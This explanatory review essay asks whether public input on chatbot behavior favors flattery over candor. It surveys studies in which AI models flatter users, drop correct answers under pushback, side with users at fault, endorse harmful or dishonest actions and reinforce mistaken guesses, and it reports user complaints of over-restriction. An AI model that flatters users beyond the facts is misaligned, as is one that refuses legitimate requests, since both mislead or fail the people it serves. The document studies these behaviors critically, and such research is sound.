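# When public input on AI behavior favors flattery over candor

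## How the public is asked about AI behavior, and what counts as flattery

Since 2023, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each asked members of the public to help decide how their AI chatbots should answer people. Over the same years, researchers have studied a fault in such models called sycophancy, or flattery, which means agreeing with, praising or affirming a user more than the facts or merits support. People often rate agreeable answers highly, so public input on how a chatbot should behave could favor flattery.

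### Flattery, validation, warmth and candor

Suppose a user cancels on a friend's birthday dinner an hour beforehand because they're tired. The friend sends an angry message, and the user replies that the friend is being dramatic. The user then asks a chatbot, "Was I in the right?" A flattering answer would be that the user did nothing wrong and deserves a more understanding friend. A warm but candid answer would be that exhaustion is a fair reason to stay home and the angry message must have stung, but an hour's notice left the friend little time to adjust and calling them dramatic probably made things worse. A cold answer would be "No. You cancelled late and then insulted your friend."

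Candor means telling users relevant truths, including unwelcome ones, without making them ask twice. Both the warm answer and the cold one are candid. Warmth is a kind and supportive manner, and it can accompany candor or flattery. Flattery can also lack warmth, as in a curt "You did nothing wrong." Validation means affirming a person's feelings, actions or views, and it is sycophantic only when it is unwarranted. The user deserves some sympathy for being tired, but not approval for the insult. Whether validation is warranted also depends on the facts. If the friend had told everyone they could drop out at the last minute, "cancelling was fine" would be accurate.

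In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into a test for sycophancy with three necessary conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope for approval; the answer must shift toward that cue; and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting a needed correction. Politeness, empathy and honest agreement do not count as sycophancy. The third condition is the hardest to apply to a quarrel, because there is no established correct answer and the chatbot has only one party's account. Li and colleagues have so far tried the test on only 48 items.

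Experimenters can separate a chatbot's tone from its agreement with the user. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot identical instructions on tone and varied only how each responded to the participant's views. Readers also seem to notice the difference. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged answers to personal and work conflicts at five levels of validation, and found them warmest at a level that affirmed the person but kept some balance and analysis. Tone and agreement are harder to separate in training. In a separate 2026 study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that making a model warmer also makes it substantially more sycophantic.

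### Where experts disagree

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and to Athenians who used false accusations for personal advantage. The word originally implied scheming, but AI researchers now mostly set motive aside and look for a pattern in a model's answers. They have not agreed on which pattern.

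Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors in them by whether the answer defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or by implication. Subdividing positions into checkable and subjective ones, and the person into traits and emotions, gives eight categories. The table applies these to the quarrel where possible and gives the number of papers covering each. A paper can count in several categories.

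| What the answer defers to | Openly | By implication |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Drops a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a mistaken premise (11) |
| An opinion or interpretation | Endorses the user's view of the quarrel (30) | Leaves out the friend's side, or hedges in the user's favor (16) |
| The user's traits | Praises the user as an unusually thoughtful friend (12) | Lowers the standard for the user without any praise (1) |
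| The user's emotions | Calls the user's anger valid whether or not it is (11) | Withholds criticism to keep the user comfortable (5) |

Research has concentrated on models giving in to factual objections, which is the easiest kind of sycophancy to measure, and has largely neglected the tactful omissions that matter in personal advice. Results depend on which behavior is tested. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark built on factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on one built on social validation.

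The same team then surveyed 106 researchers who had written on sycophancy or a related topic, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They agreed less when rating 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Agreement between individual experts' ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although the group's average was stable.

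The specialists surveyed by Ye and colleagues gave their highest average sycophancy rating, 2.13, to a model that abandons a correct position when the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, and affirming feelings as valid regardless of whether that is appropriate scored 1.40. Omitting feedback that could hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, with a wide spread, and a generally positive tone scored −0.64. Specialists rated deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open or implied, but on average they rated deference to the user as a person as sycophantic only when it was open. The exact boundary should be treated with some caution, because this last result weakened when negative ratings were treated as zeros, and the sample was mostly academic and two-thirds American. Still, public input is most likely to stray into the disputed behaviors, for example when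 people vote for a chatbot that spares users' feelings, which specialists don't agree is flattery.

OpenAI's rules have stated since February 2025 that the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them", and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes flattery as corrosive. But Ye and colleagues found that neither company clearly addresses hedging, selective framing or omission.

### Two routes from public opinion to a model

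Public opinion can influence a model through the ratings developers use in training, or through developers' written rules for how the model should behave.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call training on human feedback "arguably the most common approach" to fitting models to human preferences. The developer starts with a model trained on large amounts of text to continue a document. People then compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their picks to train a second model, the preference or reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the chatbot toward answers with high scores. If six raters in ten prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the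 flattering answer scores about 0.4 points higher, and training pushes the chatbot toward it. An answer can score higher for clear writing, kindness or undeserved agreement, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that such comparisons do not reveal why a rater preferred an answer.

When a model is trained from a written constitution, an AI model does much of the judging that human raters would otherwise do. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a written principle, rewrites it, and learns from the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, which is why many of Anthropic's early principles begin "Choose the response that". These picks replace human ones in training the preference model. People who help write the principles influence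 every comparison, but they do not control how a model applies a loose phrase such as "most friendly" to a quarrel over a birthday dinner.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override, from defaults, which hold until someone asks for something different. Tone can shift with the context. Truthfulness is also a default, but only an explicit instruction can override it, and the company lists avoiding sycophancy among its default norms. So a user who writes "just cheer me up" has given an instruction, while one who asks whether they were in the right has not. The dispute over flattery is mainly about the second user.

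*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate stated principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Critics could read a written rule that favored flattery and object to it, but ratings can lead a model to flatter without anyone having proposed it.

### Four ways of asking

A public-input process is any organized way of asking people outside a company how its models should behave. The simplest is a survey. Researchers for PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should consistently show and any behavior they did not want to see. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who analyzed them, treat them as "top of mind" views. The answers are stated preferences, meaning what people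 say they want when asked in general terms, and participants did not have to choose between honesty and comfort when giving them.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ. For each prompt they ranked four candidate answers, explained the ranking, scored ready-made grading criteria and wrote some of their own. This method measures rated preference, meaning what people favor when they have to choose among particular answers. OpenAI staff and an AI model then looked for patterns in the rankings and drafted changes to the Model Spec, but OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals reflected their views. OpenAI also chose the prompts. A person who judges a reply to someone else's quarrel has less at stake than the person who quarreled, and may find candor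 easier to like.

In online rule-writing, participants draft the rules themselves. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) cite a growing consensus in *Collective Constitutional AI* that developers should not be the only ones deciding how models behave. For the project the paper describes, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements or add new ones. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anthropic condensed the results into 75 principles. Because people vote on each statement separately, a participant can approve both "be truthful" and "be friendly" without saying which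 should take priority when they conflict.

A deliberative poll takes the most effort. Organizers first poll a random, representative sample. They then give its members balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and repeat the original poll (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *What is Deliberative Polling®?*). The lab presents the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it could become better informed. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes such a poll on chatbots, which Meta sponsored in October 2023. Over a weekend of video discussions, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Another 1,108 people answered both questionnaires without deliberating, so that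 the organizers could separate the effect of discussion from the passage of time. Participants had to face trade-offs, but only those the organizers had written into the proposals.

### The question, and how far it is hypothetical

If a fair and representative process favored a model that, by default, affirms users beyond what the facts support, should the developer adopt that result? The question is partly hypothetical, because nobody appears to have published a process in which the public voted for flattery as such.

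A few results come close to favoring flattery. In Meta's deliberative poll, between 61% of participants in the United States and 76% in Germany favored, after deliberating, chatbots that use a person's emotional cues to "offer the greatest potential support", provided the user knows. *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favored human-like AI agents that can respond to such cues. The American public's principles for Anthropic include choosing the answer "least likely to judge and condemn users". Each result could push a model toward telling the user that the friend was at fault, but none requires it, since the warm but candid answer also responds to emotion and condemns nobody.

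Other results, however, suggest that the public values honesty in AI. Truthfulness was the value PRISM respondents named most often, at 49%, and the public's principles for Anthropic call for truth and accuracy several times. OpenAI also found high agreement between its participants' rankings and its own principles on honesty. Ratings, in which people reward particular answers without voting on a rule, give stronger grounds for concern. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% thought training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% thought users prefer sycophantic answers.

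## What people say they want from AI

When people tell researchers in general terms that they want a truthful AI, most seem to be thinking of factual errors rather than unwelcome truths about themselves.

### What people mean by truthfulness

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the PRISM answers by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, friendliness and care in 23%, and usefulness and politeness in 22% each. The sorting required judgment, and two people who coded the same tenth of the answers agreed only moderately, so small differences between these figures mean little.

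Most people who asked for truthfulness simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted expert consensus, reliable sources or peer-reviewed science. Some wanted to hear unpopular or politically incorrect things, which could conflict with deferring to experts. Many also wanted the AI to admit when it is unsure. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suspect that the emphasis on facts reflects frustration with "hallucinations" (false statements that models invent) or media attention to them.

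These wishes mostly concern claims that someone could check. A chatbot could get every fact right, cite its sources and still tell a user who cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner that they did nothing wrong. So the 49% is good evidence that people object to false information, but weaker evidence that they want candor about their own conduct.

A few respondents came closer to addressing that question. Some critics of AI guardrails wanted the truth even if "it hurts", although they mostly had censorship and political correctness in mind. By contrast, one respondent wanted an AI that would "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another thought "a false compassion would go a long way", but neither asked the AI to take their side.

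In an exploratory analysis, men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness. People with graduate or professional degrees were about 9 points less likely to ask for friendliness and 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The balance between requests for friendliness and truthfulness in a public-input process could therefore depend partly on whom the organizers recruit.

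*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found a similar priority in a survey of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. It compared support for four reasons to adjust what AI systems produce: accuracy, safety, reducing bias, and portraying the world as it ought to be. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries, and Germans were especially cautious about the other two. But accuracy again meant getting facts right, and the survey did not cover personal advice.

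### By default or on request

PRISM respondents often attached conditions to their wishes. One wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language "unless expressly requested". The question encouraged this by inviting people to describe different behavior for different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling. Still, many people evidently see a model's behavior as a starting point that users can change, like OpenAI's defaults.

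Someone with this view could want the chatbot to be candid by default but to comfort anyone who asks for comfort. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a ranking of two answers cannot record such a condition. But the respondents did not say what should count as a request for comfort.

Respondents also disagreed about how far a model should adapt to its user. About 12% asked for some customization, including one who wanted answers that fit their religious views. Another 1% objected to it, and one of them said an AI should not "change its behavior based on its interactions with me".

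### Worries about sycophancy and over-restriction

The largest set of stated views comes from Anthropic. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude first asked what they would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, and later asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to their values. Claude then sorted the answers, and one interview could count toward several concerns.

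In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 10.8% of interviewees worried about sycophancy, which the company defined as AI that is too permissive or agreeable and encourages delusions. One American said Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of their family's problems and "should have been more critical of me". Slightly more people, 11.7%, worried about over-restriction, which covered excessive safety measures, the blocking of legitimate uses, and paternalistic filtering.

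The first figure alone might lead a company to make its chatbot push back more, while the second alone might lead it to stop deciding what is good for its users. About one interviewee in nine raised each worry, so neither figure gives the company a clear mandate.

The complaints are compatible, though, because a chatbot can refuse too many requests and also flatter the people whose requests it accepts. The same interviewee may have complained of both. In one quotation that Anthropic filed under over-restriction, an interviewee warns of AI that is "too timid, too smoothed, too optimized for avoiding discomfort", which sounds more like a request for candor than for indulgence. In the birthday quarrel, a chatbot could say that the insult was a mistake and then help the user write whatever message they chose, which should satisfy both groups. The two groups would be more likely to disagree about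 a chatbot that kept correcting a user who had asked it only to listen.

In Anthropic's study, far fewer people mentioned sycophancy than unreliability (26.7%), but they had to raise it unprompted. More people report sycophancy when a questionnaire lists it. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), pollsters surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, including simple amusement. Given a list of things AI might "ever seem to" do, 35% ticked "agree with you too much". The share was 39% among heavy users and 23% among light ones (Rainie and Husser 2026, detailed tables). The two studies covered different populations, so the way the question was asked may not explain the whole difference from Anthropic's figure.

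In the same poll, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, and 65% said they often or sometimes feel comforted after using it. The pollsters did not ask whether the validation was deserved, or whether the people who found AI too agreeable wanted it to change.

### Emotional support and certainty

Using AI for emotional support is common well beyond the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had worked with Anthropic on the public's principles, questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 67% of respondents use AI for emotional support at least monthly and 15% do so daily. One in five would rely on such support even knowing that it isn't "genuine".

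CIP also asked people how using AI affects their beliefs. Afterward, 44.5% feel more certain of them and only 4.8% feel less certain. CIP warns that an AI can reinforce false beliefs just by consistently agreeing with people. That worry is reasonable, but these answers can't confirm it. Some people may have become more certain because they learned they were right, and self-reports can't show how many were mistaken.

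People were more willing to restrict the comfort AI gives to children. In the Global Dialogues, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1% supported actively discouraging attachment.

### Users who catch flattery, and users who value it

Some users have found their own ways to detect flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments by 54,014 people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Some users spotted stock openings that called every question brilliant. Others gave ChatGPT ideas they knew were bad, such as a weak business plan, to see whether it would object. Users also compared its answers with other chatbots' answers, or asked the same question in a different tone to see whether the verdict changed.

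Users who noticed flattery tried to reduce it or skipped over the compliments. One had learned not to hint at the answer they expected, so they would ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether bananas had made them ill. Others wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and some switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Users can only take these steps if they notice the flattery. One user had been convinced that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, and abandoned the work after realizing that the praise meant little.

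Noshin and colleagues also found people who valued the affirmation. Many of them were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or lacked friends and family to turn to, and some said ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues conclude that trying to eliminate sycophancy may be misguided. They estimate that 9.46% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive feelings about it or related behavior. These figures come from counting words in posts found by keyword search, so they don't reliably measure opinion.

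*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, describes a similar division. Some participants disliked a chatbot that acted as a "yes man", and one feared never questioning their own behavior. Others valued affirmation, often because they had little human support. One participant would turn to a chatbot for affirmation about identifying as a trans man, because looking for it elsewhere can be slow and disheartening and can even expose them to transphobia. The study discusses this under sycophancy, but affirming someone's identity need not go beyond the facts, so some people who seem to defend flattery may be defending validation they deserve.

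### Honesty, pushback and warmth in one survey

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) is the survey that comes closest to covering comfort and candor together. It sampled 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health concerns. About half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Respondents rated how important seven qualities were in an AI's responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

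Honesty about uncertainty and limitations scored highest, at 4.46, followed by respectful pushback at 4.21 and emotional warmth at 3.99. The honesty item concerned the AI's own limits, so pushback is the better match for candor. Pushback scored only 0.22 points higher than warmth, and participants rated each quality separately, so they never had to choose between them. Still, these participants had more reason than most people to want comfort, and they did not rate warmth above pushback.

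Survey participants also distinguished warmth from flattery. Nearly three-quarters had experienced sycophancy, and they rejected it more firmly than any other behavior in the survey. Most of those who had encountered warmth wanted it. Participants who reported more sycophancy also tended to report worse outcomes, although people who were already doing badly may have noticed or remembered it more. The rejection of sycophancy is also limited as evidence, because anyone who calls an answer sycophantic already thinks it goes too far, and people who agree in condemning sycophancy can still disagree about where it begins.

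Participants did have to choose on one question, which asked them to rank six responses to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. Three responses offered crisis resources or a handoff to a human, and the other three kept the AI engaged with the user. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year favored resources and handoffs by an average of 1.30 rank places, compared with only 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. A survey of the general public would mostly record the views of people who are not at risk, so a rule based on it could differ from what the people most affected want.

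### What general questions leave out

Few people like to admit that they want flattery. None of the PRISM respondents asked for social recognition or self-respect, though two-thirds of the people in CIP's Global Dialogues use AI for emotional support. Embarrassment could explain why no PRISM respondent asked, but so could the brief format or the date. PRISM collected the answers in late 2023, when people had less experience of confiding in chatbots. None of these studies tested whether people gave the answer they thought respectable.

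Most of the samples also consist of people who chose to use AI and kept using it. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who had already found Claude valuable. Anyone who left because the chatbot was too fawning or too cold was less likely to be included. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that only about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. Non-users can have a stake in the answers too, like the friend whose birthday dinner the user missed.

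General questions also let people ask for everything at once. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that PRISM participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 on average, factuality at 88.7 and fluency at 86.8, on a scale from 0 to 100. Thirty-three of the 1,396 people studied gave all seven qualities the same score. What people say they want also doesn't reliably predict what they reward. Many PRISM respondents wanted AI to admit uncertainty, but *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that participants' ratings of actual answers did not favor it.

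Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend telling people about the trade-offs when asking what they want. For flattery, that could mean explaining the link between warmth and sycophancy in training, then asking how much warmth people would give up for a chatbot that tells them when they are in the wrong.

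## What people prefer when they use a flattering AI

In experiments on personal problems, people have mostly preferred a flattering chatbot to a critical or neutral one. They have not preferred an extra-flattering chatbot to an ordinary one, probably because ordinary chatbots already flatter. The effects of flattery on users' judgment depend heavily on what researchers compared it with.

### Flattery compared with disapproval

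*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the most widely cited evidence. The researchers first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and found that on average the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

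Three preregistered experiments, whose analysis plan the team published in advance, then tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot had instructions either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. The endorsing version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

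Flattery made participants more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in their own. They were also less willing to apologize, take the initiative or change their behavior, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in their own. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

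Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. They reported 6–8% more trust in the flattering AI's ability and 6–9% more in its integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

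One of the experiments on imagined quarrels also varied the tone of the replies. People trusted the adviser's integrity more when the reply was flattering, but a warm, human-like style narrowed that gap by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. The narrowing was barely statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues found no similar change in rated quality, intention to return, or how far flattery swayed people. Still, it suggests that people may trust a candid answer more when it is warm.

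The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants in earlier tests often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show whether flattery raised people's conviction or disapproval lowered it. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so the disapproving chatbot may have pushed some people to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. The team also measured intentions rather than actions, and studied only English speakers in the United States.

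Each participant had only one brief exchange. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who was not involved in the study, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse over longer interactions. Calacci calls the results "a bit of a floor" in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

### Flattery compared with neutrality

People might prefer flattery only because they dislike criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested this by including a neutral chatbot. The underlying model tended to flatter even without being told to, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to run each of the neutral chatbot's answers through a model a second time to remove validating language.

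In one experiment, 500 Americans each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave objective advice.

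So people evidently like affirmation for its own sake, though almost half of the participants preferred one of the other two. Choosing a conversation partner is also different from choosing a rule, because someone could enjoy the flattering conversation most and still think the challenging chatbot would be a better default for everyone.

A longer experiment assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering. The flattering chatbot's users found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Although they spent as much time with other people,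 they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Their judgment changed less than the results from *Science* might suggest. People who used the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their intellectual humility did not differ from the neutral group's. In a further 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

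### The gap between accuracy and approval

A comparison with an ordinary chatbot is especially useful because developers have to choose between their model's existing manner and some alternative. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used hidden instructions to give OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini three manners. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly flattering one led with affirmation and raised concerns gently, and a strongly flattering one never contradicted the user. A fourth version, the baseline, had no added instructions.

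The first test of the four versions involved no human participants. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version still ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly flattering version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one. All four scored between 53% and 55% on general-knowledge questions without this pressure, so they had about the same knowledge but differed greatly in how readily they abandoned correct answers.

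In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants each used one version to discuss three policy proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective version scored lower for respect and satisfaction than all three others, and lower for trust than the baseline. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of the three measures.

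Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but the study does not show that people prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, where participants had no errors to catch. The objective version was also told to keep its answers brief and skip unnecessary praise, as well as to push back directly, while the flattering versions were told to be warm. Participants may have disliked its brusqueness more than its willingness to disagree. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small advantage for extra flattery.

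The four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in roughly 37% of discussions. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, although the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline. A good objection can reasonably make someone less sure about a contested policy question, but participants may not enjoy becoming less sure or reward it in their ratings.

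The second study tested whether franker feedback produces better work. Another 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, then revised them after at least two rounds of feedback. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly flattering one. Their writing improved by 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale, compared with 0.24 for the strongly flattering version, but final quality did not differ significantly between any of the groups. An AI model graded the emails, and the tasks may have been too easy for better feedback to make much difference, so the results may not apply to harder work.

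### Flattering advice compared with no advice

Many critics of sycophancy expect it to push people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks from behavioral economics, such as sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or investing in a fund. Each participant did ten tasks, stating their initial leaning before each one. They then either decided alone or first talked for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. One imitated ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and the other had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

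Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised favored the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering chatbot. But the ordinary chatbot still brought opposed participants closer together. Among people who decided alone, those leaning toward a higher choice and those leaning toward a lower one ended up 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary) apart. Talking to the chatbot moved the first group down by 0.11 and the second up by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth (0.22, with the difference due to rounding). Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

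Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice worked because it contained information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the participant's leaning, and choices converged more when it made more such arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, participants' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. People may also discount advice they expect to be flattering. Choices converged more among people who use AI at least weekly, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

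Extra flattery removed most of the benefit. After talking to the more flattering chatbot, opposed participants ended up about as far apart as those who decided alone. So the study shows that moderately flattering advice can be better than none, and that less flattery would probably have been better still.

Extra flattery did not make participants like the chatbot more. On five-point scales, they rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants had a reason to answer that question honestly, because they knew their choice might decide which chatbot they got later. These results are good evidence that people did not want more flattery, but the differences are too small to be good evidence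 that people disliked it.

The tasks involved small sums or hypothetical choices, and none resembled a quarrel with a friend. Nor is convergence always an improvement, since two people can reasonably disagree about how much to give a stranger.

### How agreement can mislead without praise

Slanted advice can still inform people if it contains something they did not already believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) examined what happens when it doesn't. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two". After each guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence that fitted the rule.

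If the chatbot picks 8-10-12 because it matches the user's guess, "up by two", the sequence can't expose the mistake, since it also fits the true rule, "all even". But the user takes it as independent evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is proportional to P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true multiplied by the hypothesis's prior probability. Far fewer sequences fit "up by two" than "all even", so 8-10-12 is a more likely example under the narrower rule. Each matching example therefore makes the user more confident in the wrong guess, even if the user reasons perfectly and the chatbot offers no praise.

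When the chatbot drew its sequences from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot chose the sequences. The ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. An enthusiastic chatbot, instructed to make participants feel intelligent, did no worse than the ordinary one, at 11.8%. Praise was evidently not the main problem in this task, where participants depended on the chatbot for every new example. A user who asks only for reasons why their friend overreacted could likewise become more confident without finding out whether the friend did.

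### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each experiment compared and found.

| Experiment | Compared flattery with | What people preferred | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproval | Flattery | More convinced they were right, less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging AI | Flattery (54.6%) | No more certain than with neutral AI |
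| Naveed and Fain | Accurate and ordinary AI | Ordinary or flattering AI over accurate AI | Opinions changed equally often |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary AI and no AI | Ordinary AI, by a very small margin | Ordinary AI moderated choices, and extra flattery undid most of this |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Not reported | Ordinary and confirming AI hid the mistake |

Much of the disagreement about judgment seems to come from what flattery is compared with. Flattery made people surer of themselves in a quarrel than disapproval did, but not surer than a neutral chatbot did. A plausible explanation is that disapproval made people reconsider while flattery left them roughly where they started. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare both groups with people who thought about their quarrel without AI advice.

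Flattery can still do harm under that explanation. A user who insulted a friend and comes away unmoved has missed a chance to put things right. The flattering chatbot in the *Science* experiments endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, so the experiments give a rough idea of what users lose when they need a critical answer and get an ordinary one. They probably overstate what a developer would gain by making its model candid, because a candid chatbot would disapprove only of users who deserved it.

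How people respond to flattery probably also depends partly on the subject. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, which had about 1,000 participants, strong flattery damaged trust and perceived competence most clearly in work conflicts, and less in some personal relationships. In relationship conflicts, people found the most extreme flattery warmer than the level just below it.

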